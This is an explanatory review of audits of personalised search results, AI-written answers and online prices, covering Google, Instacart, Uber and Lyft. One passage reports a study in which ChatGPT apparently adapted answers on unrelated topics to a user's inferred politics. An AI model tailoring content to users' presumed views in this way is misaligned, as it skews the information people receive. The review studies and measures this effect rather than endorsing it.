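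The more often a puppet had visited the websites on its list, the more of them Google showed it, especially among the top stories. Hannak and colleagues, by contrast, had found no effect of history in their audits of 2012 and 2013. However, Google did not generally give Republican puppets more conservative pages than Democratic puppets in the same city. Location had a larger effect. Puppets of every kind got more liberal results in Democratic cities than in Republican ones, mainly because Google favoured local news sites. The published paper reports strong evidence of political differences between cities and only limited evidence of differences between users within a city.

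Google could favour familiar websites without favouring a puppet's politics because the familiar sites that reached the first page were mostly popular and fairly centrist. The partisan sites on the puppets' lists were usually too obscure to appear there. This limits the finding. Fox News is popular enough to appear, so the effect could be stronger on a real conservative who reads it every day than it was on the puppets.

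Because location affects results, many people do get results that lean toward their own views. Most people in a liberal city are liberal, and Google shows them more liberal local news even if it uses no information about their politics. The researchers point out that readers of local newspapers were in much the same position before the internet.

Damião and colleagues found a comparable effect of location in 2024, when their bots searched for terms related to the Israel-Palestine conflict. Results differed more between countries for these terms than for everyday ones, and the news articles that bots in different countries received leaned differently on the conflict. How far they leaned is uncertain, because ChatGPT rated as neutral many articles that human raters considered pro-Israel. The researchers also found that browsing history affects Google's results. By their account, some bots had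 read news about the conflict and others had read about topics such as films and sport, but none had read only one side, so this finding does not show a filter bubble either.

### Results shown and results clicked

Many studies of political news online use records of what people clicked. These records can make Google appear to send users to partisan news even when most of its results are mainstream. For example, a user might click the only partisan link on a page whose other nine links go to mainstream newspapers.

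For a 2022 paper, whose final version appeared in *Nature* in 2023, Robertson and colleagues used a browser extension to save the Google pages that volunteers saw in everyday use during the American elections of 2018 and 2020. It saved 105,327 pages from 276 people in 2018 and 227,659 pages from 459 people in 2020. The researchers also recorded which results people clicked and which websites they visited by any route, and scored the news sites in each set. The table gives the difference between the average scores of strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

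| News sites | 2018 | 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shown in Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Clicked in Google results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited by any route | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The 0.134 gap for all visits in 2020 is the same as the gap between Fox News and Breitbart. The 0.037 gap for results shown is only slightly larger than the one between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*. Even that small gap may not come from personalisation, because the volunteers wrote their own queries. In 2020, strong Republicans saw slightly more right-leaning news than independents, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for query wording.

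In 2020, only 0.72% of Google results pages contained an unreliable news site. Strong Republicans visited these sites more than strong Democrats did, but Google did not show them to strong Republicans more often.

The researchers conclude that people's own choices, more than Google's algorithm, explain how much partisan and unreliable news they read. For search, the data support this, with two reservations. People can only click on what Google shows them, and they click far more on the top results, so a click is never entirely the user's own choice. The researchers also observed people without changing anything, so the study cannot show what people would have read if Google had ranked the results differently.

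### Personalisation in AI-written answers

All of these audits examined lists of links, but Google now often puts an AI Overview above them. In spring 2026, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending queries for *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026). Google showed an AI Overview for 13.7% of them and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions, but less often for political topics. Almost 30% of the websites cited in the overviews were missing from the first page of ordinary results, so an audit of the links can't establish which sources an overview uses. Xu and colleagues ran every search from Virginia in a fresh browser, so they could not observe personalisation.

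*Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki and Noguchi, 2026) tested whether chatbots that search the web choose different sources for different users. The researchers asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash questions about 13 political parties in the United States and Japan. They gave the models three user profiles that differed in political knowledge and ideology, and collected 3,861 answers. The profiles had little influence on the types of sources in the answers.

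This is weaker evidence against a filter bubble than it may seem. The researchers, most of whom work for the company QueryLift, wanted to know how easily someone could plant false information in the answers, so they classified sources by how hard it is to publish in them, not by political lean. If a model cited a conservative newspaper for one user and a liberal newspaper for another, both might be in the same class.

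The wording of an answer can also change while its sources stay the same. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, found signs of this kind of personalisation in ChatGPT, though they did not study web search. They gave the chatbot typically Republican or Democratic opinions on abortion, gun rights, vaccination and diversity programmes, without naming a party. In some tests they entered the opinions as standing instructions. In others they tried to get ChatGPT to store them in its memory. It saved nothing when they repeated the statements up to ten times, and began to save the opinions only after they had argued for them in conversation.

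They then asked eight questions on other subjects in new chats. Answers for the Republican user mentioned the economy and local matters more often, while answers for the Democratic user mentioned democracy and global matters more often. Both methods of supplying the opinions had similar effects. With eight questions and three accounts, the study is too small to show how strong the effect is, and Karadal and Keküllüoğlu acknowledge that some of the variation is random. Still, it suggests that a model can infer a user's politics from a few opinions and adapt its answers on unrelated subjects.

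Google has meanwhile let its search AI use more personal information. In *A more tailored Google Search that's uniquely yours*, Stein (2026) announced on 23 November 2026 that users of AI Mode, Google's conversational search, could choose to connect Google Wallet, Google Drive and the Gemini chatbot, as well as the apps already available. Google is also starting to tailor both AI Mode and AI Overviews to people's recent searches, according to Newsroom America's *Google Search Now Connects to Wallet, Drive and Gemini for Personalised Answers* (2026). AI Mode may therefore draw on a person's Gemini conversations about abortion or immigration if they have connected the two.

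The best available conclusion about ranked links is still the older one, that people's location and search terms affect their results more than their party does. The evidence is ageing, since the latest audit covered here that compared Democratic and Republican users ended in early 2021. The question is open for AI-written answers, because none of the recent audits covered here compared the answers Google's AI gives to a Democrat and a Republican who ask the same question.

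Auditors could adapt Matter and Hodler's design for this purpose, using accounts in the same city with opposite political histories. They would have to compare the text of the answers as well as the sources. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* reports that Google often rewords an AI Overview even for identical searches, so auditors would also have to allow for this variation. Google plans to add a "Personalization" icon to tailored answers, showing which personal context AI Mode used. Recruited users could share this information with auditors, who would still need their own comparisons to check whether it is complete.

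## Do online shops charge different people different prices?

Online shops do charge different people different prices. Auditors have mostly traced the differences to where buyers live, what device they use, whether they are logged in, or random price tests. There is much less evidence that prices depend on a person's income or habits.

Prices are easier to compare than pages of search results because each price is a single number, but price differences are harder to explain. Tax, shipping, exchange rates and local costs can make a product more expensive for one buyer than for another. Outsiders cannot see a shop's costs, so they often cannot tell whether a difference is price discrimination.

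### Prices that depend on location

In December 2012, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the office-supplies chain Staples varied its online prices according to where it thought the visitor lived. TheBlaze (2012) repeats the newspaper's example of two women a few miles apart who saw the same stapler for $15.79 and $14.29. The newspaper tested 42,000 ZIP codes (American postal areas) and more than 1,000 randomly selected products. Prices varied for about a third of the products, according to an extract on the blog mathbabe (2013), and the higher and lower prices differed by about 8% on average.

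Competition explained most of the pattern. Staples offered discounts to customers within 20 miles of a rival such as OfficeMax or Office Depot, which VentureBeat describes as the biggest single factor. A shop needs only a visitor's rough location to apply such a rule, but the areas with discounts had higher average incomes. People in rural areas, which are poorer, tended to pay more. The newspaper also named Home Depot, Rosetta Stone and Discover Financial Services. According to IRE's *WSJ finds websites base varying prices, offers on user data*, the companies replied that their physical shops varied prices in the same way and that costs differed between places.

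ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, found a similar effect on an ethnic group in 2015. The Princeton Review, which prepares students for university admission tests, priced its online tutoring by ZIP code. The same course cost $6,600 in some areas and up to $8,400 in others. Asians were almost twice as likely as other people to get one of the higher prices, although nothing suggested that the company used ethnicity to set prices.

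In a made-up example, a company charges more in a district of 100,000 people, 10,000 of them Asian, than in the rest of the region, where 40,000 of 900,000 people are Asian. The higher price applies to 20% of the region's Asians (10,000 of 50,000) but only 9.5% of everyone else (90,000 of 950,000). Asians are therefore about 2.1 times as likely to face it, even if the company chose the district for its high rents. An auditor who changed only the ethnicity of a test customer would find no difference in price. To detect the effect, the auditor has to combine prices with data on who lives where.

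*Unintended Consequences of Geographic Targeting*, which describes the method behind ProPublica's finding, gives the actual ratio as 1.8. The analysis is based on where people live, so it does not separate ethnicity from income, and it counts residents instead of customers. High-income areas were also twice as likely to get a higher price, according to Business Insider's *The Princeton Review's pricing method has a terrible impact on Asians*, though some affluent parts of Dallas got the lowest. The Princeton Review told ProPublica that its prices reflected its costs and the competition in each market (Fortune, 2015).

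### A wider search for price differences

The newspaper's investigation of Staples drew on research at Telefónica and a university in Barcelona, which had found prices for e-books and office equipment that varied with location. To cover more shops, Mikians, Gyarmati and colleagues released a browser extension called $heriff (*Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce*, 2013). When a user highlighted a price, the extension requested the same page from 14 places around the world and showed the user the prices it got. Between January and May 2013, 340 users in 18 countries made 1,500 checks on 600 websites.

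The researchers then chose 21 retailers where the extension had revealed price differences and checked up to 100 products at each, every day for a week. At most of these retailers, prices differed between locations on nearly every request, typically by 10% to 30%. The retailers were not a random sample, so these figures don't measure how common the practice was among all online shops.

To rule out other explanations, Mikians and colleagues requested each price from all locations at almost the same time and repeated the measurements. They also ignored any difference small enough for exchange rates to explain, and checked by hand whether tax, shipping or customs duties could account for the rest. At a shop selling photography equipment, prices differed between locations by the same percentage for cheap and expensive products. A clothing manufacturer seemed to add a fixed amount in one location,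 which made little difference to its more expensive clothes. A fixed amount may well reflect a cost such as handling. A fixed percentage looks more like a mark-up, though a sales tax would have the same effect.

Prices were generally lower in the United States and Brazil than in Europe, and highest in Finland. Some shops also varied their prices within a country. One home-improvement retailer charged more in New York than in Chicago. Amazon's prices differed between countries but were the same across American cities.

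To test for personal pricing, the researchers gave one browser the browsing history of an affluent person and another the history of a bargain hunter. When both browsers requested prices from the same location at the same time, the prices were the same. Prices of Kindle e-books did differ between three Amazon accounts and a browser that was not logged in, but the differences followed no clear pattern.

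### Real accounts compared with a control pair

In *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*, Hannak, Soeller and colleagues (2014) adapted the method they had used on Google. They studied ten large retailers, including Walmart, Best Buy and Home Depot, and six travel sites. They recruited 300 Mechanical Turk workers, with 100 each for the retailers, hotels and rental cars. As in the Google study, each participant's searches (20 per site) passed through a relay that added a control pair, in this case two browsers without cookies. All requests came from one IP address in Boston, so differences in IP address could not affect the prices.

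On most sites, fewer than 0.5% of products had a different price for the participant than for the controls. The share was higher on Home Depot, Sears and several travel sites, where it also exceeded the share that differed between the two controls, but it was no more than 3.6% on any site. A few differences were large. One participant saw a hotel at $633 while both controls saw it at $565, and on some travel sites the gap reached hundreds of dollars. Where prices differed, participants saw higher prices than the controls on average.

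The differences were concentrated among 2% to 12% of participants, depending on the site, and many of these people got different prices on several sites. The researchers could not find out what these participants had in common. Browser and operating system did not explain the differences, and cookies are usually random strings of characters that an outsider cannot interpret.

### How auditors measure price steering

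Orbitz, a travel site, once steered Mac users in some places towards expensive hotels by ranking those hotels higher, a practice it dropped after a month. The Jaccard index and Kendall's tau can show that two buyers received different products or a different order, but not whether one buyer saw dearer products first. Hannak and colleagues therefore added a measure from search-engine research, normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). It normally indicates how close a ranking comes to an ideal one, with the most relevant results on top. The researchers replaced relevance with price, so that the "ideal" page lists the dearest products first. The score for a page with prices p₁, p₂ and so on, from top to bottom, is

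DCG = p₁ + p₂/log₂2 + p₃/log₂3 + … + pₖ/log₂k

They divided this by the score of the most expensive page possible, which they built by pooling the products shown to the participant and both controls and sorting them by price, highest first. A result of 1 means the shop showed this page.

Suppose a site lists three hotels, at $300, $200 and $100. Listing the most expensive first gives a score of 300 + 200 + 100/1.585, or about 563, and listing the cheapest first gives 100 + 200 + 300/1.585, or about 489. The cheapest-first list therefore has an nDCG of 489/563, or about 0.87. If one buyer's pages consistently score 1 and the controls' pages score 0.87, the site is steering that buyer towards expensive hotels.

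The formula gives the first two places equal weight because log₂2 is 1, so a shop could move its most expensive hotel from second place to first without changing the score. The score also rises if the products on a page are more expensive, whatever their order, so auditors still need the other two measures to tell what changed.

Among the 300 participants, the researchers found signs of steering only at Sears, which placed cheaper products nearer the top for participants than for the controls. They could draw no conclusion about Expedia or Hotels.com, because even the two controls' results rarely matched each other there.

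Hannak and colleagues used sock puppets to find out which traits mattered. They varied the browser, the operating system, whether the user was logged in, and the history of clicks and bookings. To create a booking history, they reserved hotel rooms and cars every night for a week and cancelled them after the experiment. One account always booked the most expensive room, at an average of $329 a night, and another the cheapest, at $108. In most of these experiments they found no effect, and the table lists the exceptions.

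| Site | What made the difference | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheaptickets and Orbitz | Being logged in | About 5% of hotels had different prices, on average $12 lower |
| Travelocity | Using Apple's mobile browser | About 5% of hotels were roughly $15 cheaper |
| Home Depot | Using a mobile browser | Mostly different and dearer products; on Android, about 6% of prices also differed, by some $0.41 |
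| Priceline | Having clicked on or booked cheap hotels | A different order, unrelated to price |
| Expedia and Hotels.com | Random assignment to a test group | Different hotels, with dearer ones nearer the top in some groups |

The Home Depot result may be a side effect of running separate websites for phones and computers. The researchers still count it as personalisation because the buyer's device determined what the shop showed.

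On Expedia, browsers with identical settings never got the same results, while some with different settings matched each other day after day. The researchers suspected that Expedia used cookies to assign each browser to a random test group. As they expected, a browser that deleted its cookies after every request kept changing groups, with 62% of its pages matching the first group's, 21% the second's and 9% the third's. Expedia confirmed that it ran such tests, as Science News also reported.

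Random groups like these can mislead an auditor who relies on one pair of control browsers. If browsers fall into the groups in the proportions above, the two controls will share a group about 44% of the time. In roughly one experiment in five, they will share a group that the test browser is not in. The controls' results will then match each other but not the test browser's, which looks exactly like personalisation. Repeating the searches does not help if every browser keeps its cookies and therefore its group, so the auditor needs several browsers for each trait.

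### Devices and browsing histories

In *Who is fiddling with prices?*, Iordanou, Soriente and colleagues (2017) expanded the earlier extension into a system called the Price $heriff. It sent each price check through other users' browsers, so that shops received requests from real people, and was designed not to alter those people's browsing histories. About 1,000 people used it over several months. The researchers found shops that charged different prices in different countries. Several retailers also charged different prices to people in the same country, which the researchers attributed to random tests rather than personal data.

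Websites can also recognise a visitor's device from its browser's language, screen size, operating system and other settings, a combination known as a fingerprint. In *An Empirical Study on Price Differentiation Based on System Fingerprints*, Hupperich, Tatang and colleagues (2017) tested whether the fingerprint affected prices on Booking.com, Hotels.com, HRS, Orbitz and the car-rental site Avis. They programmed a browser to imitate 332 real fingerprints and kept the destination, dates and country of the request fixed. Among more than 4.37 million results, they counted almost 50,000 price differences, or about 1.12%. Booking.com had the most and Avis had almost none.

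They also ran eleven statistical tests on three of the hotel sites, and ten showed statistically significant price differences between fingerprints. Most of these differences were under one euro and could be explained by currency conversion or rounding. In a test of this size, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. A few fingerprints were shown higher prices. For example, when the researchers searched Hotels.com from France, the median price was €80 for one fingerprint and €74 for all the others.

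To find out which settings caused the price differences, Hupperich and colleagues took pairs of fingerprints that had been shown high and low prices and changed one setting at a time. They counted a change in price only if it reversed when they restored the old setting. Language was involved most often, in about a third of cases. Switching from American English to German, for example, changed prices by an average of 8.9%. Because the researchers chose pairs with different prices, the results do not show how often language affects prices in general.

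On some sites, prices differed more consistently by the country a request came from. For the same set of hotels, Booking.com's median price was €109 for requests from the Netherlands and €79 for requests from Germany. Orbitz's median was around €75 in every country tested.

*Your Browsing History May Cost You* (Karan, Balepur and Sundaram, 2023) found better evidence that behaviour can affect prices. Karan and colleagues argue that an audit works only if the seller notices the trait the auditor is testing. A shop might charge rich people more, but the auditor won't detect this if the shop doesn't recognise an "affluent" browsing history as a rich person's. They therefore assumed only that sellers could tell apart browsers that had visited different websites. They created nine profiles and used them to run 50 hotel searches over 116 days on Kayak, a site that collects offers from many sellers.

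The researchers estimated that two profiles would see different prices by chance in 2.3% of comparisons. For some profiles and sellers, the probability of seeing a different price from the best-performing profile reached 60%. The expected loss was at most about $3, compared with a chance difference of $0.09. Many but not all sellers showed this effect, and the researchers found a similar one for flights. Browsing history seems to have affected what these sellers charged, but the study does not establish what the sellers inferred from it. A browser with no history did not get the best hotel prices, so deleting cookies is not a reliable way to save money.

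### The Instacart audit

The best-known recent audit tested grocery prices on Instacart, an American delivery and pick-up service that sells for many supermarket chains. The think tank Groundwork Collaborative ran it in September 2025 with Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, and the journalism organisation More Perfect Union. They published the results that December as *Same Cart, Different Price*.

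The auditors recruited 437 volunteers for five tests, covering three Safeway and two Target stores. In four of the tests, volunteers joined a video call, selected the same store and added the same 18 to 20 products to their baskets. They did this at the same time, so price changes over time could not explain the differences between the prices they saw. They took screenshots of the prices but did not buy anything. At Safeway they chose to collect the order so that delivery could not affect the price.

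For the fifth test, volunteers sat together in a conference room in Washington, D.C., about a mile from the store. The results resembled those of the other four tests, so the volunteers' own locations probably did not explain the differences.

Many volunteers submitted incomplete screenshots or chose the wrong product, size or store. After removing these records, the auditors had usable data from 193 people, 14 of them from the conference room. They found more than one price for 74% of the products. For those products, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. A dozen eggs at one Safeway had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. Basket totals at a store varied by about 7% on average. At a Safeway in Seattle, baskets cost some people $114.34 and others $119.85 or $123.93.

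Most volunteers belonged to a group whose members saw identical prices for every product. At a Target in Saint Paul, Minnesota, nearly everyone fell into one of seven such groups. A group with a high total price did not always pay more for each product. One volunteer with the lowest total saw the highest prices for peanut butter and carrots.

Some products had the same price for everyone but different "original" prices. All the volunteers at one Safeway could buy a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but Instacart showed some of them an original price of $5.29 and others as much as $5.59. The second group would have thought they were getting a bigger discount.

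In November 2025, the auditors ran a smaller test of two products at 15 retailers with 88 volunteers. They saw signs of similar experiments at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts, but did not include this test in their main figures.

### A price test or personal prices?

The auditors also asked volunteers about their age, race, gender, income and past use of Instacart, then compared average prices between groups. They also ran regressions that accounted for several traits at once and compared people looking at the same product. None of the traits had a statistically significant effect on price.

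This result fits a price test much better than personalised pricing, because randomly assigned groups should not differ systematically in age or income. The small number of groups with identical prices also fits a price test, though a company could create similar groups from personal data.

The audit could have missed a small effect. At a Target in North Canton, Ohio, the shares of volunteers at each basket total imply a standard deviation of about 2.5%. With that much variation, comparing two equal halves of the 193 people would usually detect a 1% difference in the average total but could easily miss a 0.5% difference. Comparisons of smaller groups would be less sensitive. The evidence on past use is weaker still, because the auditors did not collect shopping histories in the Safeway tests. They also did not test other information a company might use, such as how often a customer buys a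 particular brand.

In *Same Cart Different Price*, a presentation about the audit, Gardner and Gedye (2026) point out that patents held by Instacart and Eversight, the pricing company Instacart bought in 2022, mention purchase history, age, household size and income. Instacart told the auditors that the patents use broad language to keep its options open. A patent can show that a company has considered a method, but not that it uses the method.

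### Could the tests cost a family $1,200 a year?

According to the audit, Instacart's price differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. Grocery spending is $363 per person per month according to Instacart's website, or $17,424 a year for four people, and 7 per cent of that is about $1,220.

The 7% is the gap between the lowest and highest basket totals, so the $1,200 is the difference between a household that always gets the highest total and one that always gets the lowest. At the Ohio Target, the highest total was 7% above the lowest, but the average was only about 2% above the lowest, because nearly 63% of people got one of the two lowest totals. On the same annual spending, 2% is about $350.

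The average total was further from the lowest at the Seattle Safeway, where only 8% of people got the lowest. But because so few people got it, the lowest total may have been a discount rather than what everyone would have paid without the test. Nobody outside the company knows what they would have paid, so the audit cannot show whether the tests raised people's bills on average.

The estimate also assumes that the household buys all its groceries through Instacart and stays in an expensive group all year, but the audit did not follow anyone over time. If Instacart regularly reassigned customers to new groups at random, high and low bills would tend to cancel out. The $1,200 figure is therefore closer to the worst case than to a typical household's loss.

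### Instacart's response

Instacart told the auditors that it assigned customers to price tests at random and used no personal or demographic data. It said only ten retail partners ran such tests and that most customers saw the standard price. It also said that food brands advertising on its platform may use data on customers' behaviour to decide on discounts.

Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added a charge to cover its costs. It had been testing how large that charge should be, and said those tests had ended.

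On 22 December 2025, about two weeks after the audit came out, Instacart announced that it would stop supporting tests of product prices. Retailers had been able to use the service since 2023, according to the Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025), and Instacart declined to say how many customers the tests had affected. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* reports that retailers and brands may still test different discounts and promotions on different customers. Two people may still pay different amounts for the same product, then, and an audit that recorded only the list price would miss the difference.

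### What regulators can learn and require

Regulators can demand to know what data a company used to set its prices, information that outside auditors cannot see. In July 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered eight companies to explain their services for setting prices with personal data. In January 2025, it reported preliminary findings that such vendors could set prices using detailed information about individuals, according to Groundwork Collaborative's summary. The Trump administration later shelved the inquiry. The FTC's findings cover what the vendors' tools could do, whereas the Instacart audit recorded actual prices. Neither shows how many shops charge people according to their personal data.

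In its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (19 August 2026), the FTC writes that the extent of personalised pricing "is not well understood". It says Congress has not given it the power to ban personalised prices in all circumstances. But it considers hiding personalisation likely to be unfair or deceptive, and therefore illegal under existing law, where customers reasonably expect everyone to get the same price. Companies would have to disclose that a price is personalised, the basis for it and the types of data involved. Telling customers only that they have a "specially selected" price would probably be misleading.

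One of the FTC's examples is a supermarket that charges a delivery customer more for milk because its data suggests the household has several children. Another is a shop that raises its online price when it detects that the customer is already in its car park. The FTC takes no position on whether such prices could be unfair even with full disclosure. The proposed statement would not be binding, and the FTC would still have to prove in each case that a company had broken the law.

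The proposal concerns prices that companies set by analysing personal data. A random price test like the one Instacart describes uses no personal data, so the disclosure rules would apparently not cover it, even though two customers would pay different prices for the same eggs. The FTC also accepts that prices may vary with regional market conditions, which is how Staples and The Princeton Review justified their price differences.

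New York's disclosure law, in force since November 2025, likewise applies only when a company uses personal data to set a price. In a January 2026 letter to Instacart, the state's attorney general asked for details of its pricing and complained that customers could find its disclosures only by clicking on fine print.

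## Can an outsider tell a personalised price from a dynamic one?

Disclosure laws such as New York's apply only to prices set with personal data, so it matters whether a price difference comes from the buyer's data or the time of the search. This is hard to establish for flights and taxi rides, whose prices can change within minutes. Suppose Ann looks up a fare at $200, the airline raises it to $220 half a minute later, and Ben looks it up half a minute after that. They see different prices even if the airline knows nothing about either of them. If an auditor's script always checked Ann's account before Ben's, a week of rising fares would look like a surcharge on Ben.

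### Air fares

Many travellers suspect that airlines raise a fare when someone looks at it again. *Crying Wolf?* (Vissers, Nikiforakis and colleagues, 2014) tested for this and other kinds of personalised pricing on 25 airlines' websites. For three weeks, a program searched each site twice a day from New York and from Leuven in Belgium. It used 66 browser profiles that differed in device, cookie settings and browsing history, and made more than 130,000 searches.

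The program ran the profiles one after another, about a minute apart, because sending all the searches at once might have disrupted the airlines' websites or led them to block it. A full round must therefore have taken about an hour. A fare could easily change in that time, so the researchers shuffled the order of the profiles in every round.

Ryanair's prices show why the order of searches matters. In 41 of 42 rounds from New York, every profile got the same lowest fare. In the remaining round, the first profiles to search got a higher fare than all the later ones, almost certainly because the fare dropped partway through. If an airline were overcharging three profiles out of ten and the profiles searched in random order, those three would all go first in only one round in 120.

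KLM's prices were much harder to interpret. Flights kept disappearing from the results and coming back, so no two profiles had the same price history over the three weeks. Most profiles got the same price in any given round, and the exceptions were different each time. That doesn't suggest a personal surcharge, but this much noise could hide a small one.

Some lasting price differences had ordinary causes. American Airlines' Argentine site charged about 19% more than its American site because Argentina had introduced a 20% tax on such purchases. Vissers and colleagues found no systematic price discrimination on airlines' own websites in early 2014, though Karan and colleagues later found that browsing history had a small effect on flight prices on Kayak.

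### Many phones in one place

In *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber*, Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2015) avoided the problem of order by having many accounts request prices at the same time. At the time, Uber calculated fares from time and distance and multiplied them by a "surge multiplier", which was normally 1 and rose when demand was high. The researchers created 43 accounts and wrote a script that imitated the phone app but never ordered a ride. Every five seconds, the script sent Uber a location the researchers had chosen and received the current multiplier, the expected wait and the positions of the nearest cars.

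The researchers first placed all 43 simulated phones at the same spot for an hour, and repeated this at random places in Manhattan and San Francisco. This served as a control and showed no noise, as the phones always received identical multipliers, waiting times and cars.

The researchers also used the test to check whether 43 people looking for a car would make Uber raise its prices. In places where they expected no surge, such as residential areas at 4 a.m., the multiplier stayed at 1 for the whole hour. Even midtown Manhattan had only about 100 rides an hour at its peak, so 43 extra customers should have had a visible effect if Uber counted people who were only looking.

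In April 2015 the researchers spread the phones across each city in turn. They found that Uber divided cities into areas with separate multipliers, which it updated every five minutes. Two people a short walk apart could therefore get very different prices if they were in different areas.

That month, phones in the same area also began to receive different multipliers for 20 to 30 seconds at a time. About 90% of these episodes affected only one of the 43 phones, which is what personalised pricing might look like. But they occurred at random times on random phones, and the odd multiplier was always the one from the previous five minutes. When the researchers sent Uber their logs, its engineers found a bug that gave random customers out-of-date multipliers. The bug could give two neighbours different prices at the same second without personalisation or any difference in supply and demand.

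### Sellers who follow each other's prices

An auditor can sometimes show that a price is dynamic by finding what it responds to. On Amazon, where many independent sellers may offer the same product, rivals' prices are public. Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016), in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, used these prices to identify sellers that were probably using software to set their own. They recorded the prices of 1,641 best-selling products every 25 minutes during two periods in 2014 and 2015, and compared each seller's price history with the lowest rival price, the second-lowest and Amazon's own.

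The researchers counted a seller as automated if its price changed at least 20 times and followed one of these three with a rank correlation of at least 0.7. This identified 543 sellers, or 2.4% of the total. Requiring only ten changes would have raised the number to 918. The researchers had no independent record of which sellers used pricing software. But if a seller's price keeps following a rival's, an auditor can explain why it moved without knowing who the buyer is.

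Amazon also sometimes showed out-of-date prices. When the researchers checked a few products every minute, old prices briefly reappeared after a change. Amazon says a new price can take up to 15 minutes to reach all its systems. An auditor who compared two accounts during those minutes could see different prices for reasons unrelated to the accounts.

### Trip records from Chicago

Outsiders cannot see most of what determines the price of a ride, such as how many drivers are nearby. Chicago partly makes up for this by requiring ride companies to report their trips, which the city publishes without names. In *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy's Price Discrimination Algorithms*, Pandey and Caliskan (2020) started with 100 million trips from November 2018 to September 2019 and kept about 68 million after removing shared rides and incomplete records. They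 calculated the average fare per mile for each neighbourhood and compared it with census data on the residents.

Fares per mile were higher in neighbourhoods with more non-white residents (an effect size of 0.32 standard deviations), more poverty (0.28), younger residents (0.69) and more education (0.24). According to GW Today's *Rideshare Users Pay More in Low-Income and Minority Neighborhoods*, speed and demand affected fares more than neighbourhood make-up did.

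Despite the paper's title, this is not evidence that companies priced riders individually. The records contain no information about riders, and the city rounds times to 15 minutes and fares to $2.50. Pandey and Caliskan suggest that the differences may arise because the algorithms respond to demand, driver supply and trip length. That would be dynamic pricing that happens to cost some groups more. Comparing fares per mile also makes short trips look expensive if the fare includes a fixed starting charge.

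Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Fairness in Black-box Algorithmic Markets*, tried to reconstruct the fare formula from 81 million later trips in Chicago, using distance, duration, time and place. Their best model's typical error was $5.35, far too large to detect a personal surcharge of a dollar or two. They used the model to estimate what taxi passengers would have paid for a ride-hailing trip. The estimate was clearly lower than the taxi fare for about 15% of taxi trips and clearly higher for less than 1%.

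Drivers have records too. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) worked with 258 British Uber drivers to analyse 1.5 million trips from before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing. Drivers' pay fell and became less predictable, while Uber's share of the fare rose. Such records show how Uber divides the fare, but not whether two passengers would have received different quotes for the same trip.

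### Consumer Reports' test of Uber and Lyft

Since about 2016, Uber and its rival Lyft have used an algorithm to quote a full price in advance instead of charging by the mile and minute. Consumer Reports, which also helped run the Instacart audit, tested these prices in March and April 2026 and published *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (2026) that June. It recruited 174 volunteers to check more than 40 routes in 18 states. For 30 of the routes, volunteers entered the same trip from home and took screenshots of the prices, generally within six minutes of one another. In Portland, Oregon, volunteers also bought rides in person.

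According to The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on Uber, Lyft, and Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), each online test involved 33 to 65 volunteers. They differed both in whether they had location sharing switched on and in whether they belonged to Uber's membership scheme.

Every route produced more than one price. For an 18-mile Lyft trip in Kansas City, 55 people got 29 different prices. About half were quoted roughly $40, seven were quoted less than $31, and one was quoted around $65. Across the 30 online routes, the median gap between the lowest and highest groups of prices was 42.4%. Consumer Reports first published 49.8%, then corrected it after Uber found errors in the data.

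The gap appears to be between final prices, after any discounts. In Phoenix, 18 volunteers recorded Uber fares for the same route during the same minute. Their starting fares ranged from about $55 to $60 (a gap of roughly 9%), and their discounted prices from $41.21 to $56.96 (38%). Discounts accounted for most of the difference on that route, and both companies admit that they use personal data to choose who gets them. The open question is whether they also personalise starting fares, which both deny. Consumer Reports says it does not dispute the denial, but doubts that market conditions alone explain the differences.

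### Did the market change between requests?

Uber argues in its *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) that two requests for the same route at slightly different times are different trips. Demand, traffic and the supply of drivers can change within seconds, but a screenshot shows the time only to the minute. Uber also holds a quoted fare for a while, so a screenshot may show a price set several moments earlier.

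The test cannot rule out dynamic pricing. Len Sherman of Columbia Business School told Consumer Reports that the test had controlled for time, supply and demand, but the article says it did not control for driver supply, traffic or network delays. In Atlanta, 37 volunteers checked a Lyft trip in the same minute, and their starting fares fell into two main groups, at about $12.93 and $14.99. Lyft might have put customers into two groups, or it might have changed the fare for everyone partway through the minute. Vissers and colleagues could separate these explanations for Ryanair because they knew the order of the searches, which screenshots taken in the same minute do not show.

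Consumer Reports found evidence against Uber's claim that no common price exists. On a route in New York, 17 of 29 volunteers got fares between $47.94 and $47.96. M. Keith Chen, an economist who helped to create Uber's surge pricing, told Consumer Reports that its data showed a baseline price. This doesn't explain why the other 12 volunteers got different fares.

Tests with people in the same room have produced mixed results. In Portland, ten volunteers bought identical airport trips and got eight different prices, though some had discounts. In CBS News' *Traffic, distance and algorithms?* (2026), eight people in Los Angeles held their phones side by side and requested five rides. When their fares differed, the gap was often only a few cents. This favours the companies' account of starting fares, although a test of eight people could easily miss a large difference that affects few customers.

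### Did the volunteers raise the price?

Both companies also argue that dozens of people checking one route may have looked like a surge in demand. Christo Wilson, a co-author of the 2015 study, told Consumer Reports that this was implausible for a few dozen people outside rush hour at a busy location. The study supports his view, but it tested a pricing system that Uber has since replaced. Consumer Reports could have answered the objection by comparing large and small groups of volunteers on the same routes, but the published results do not include such a comparison.

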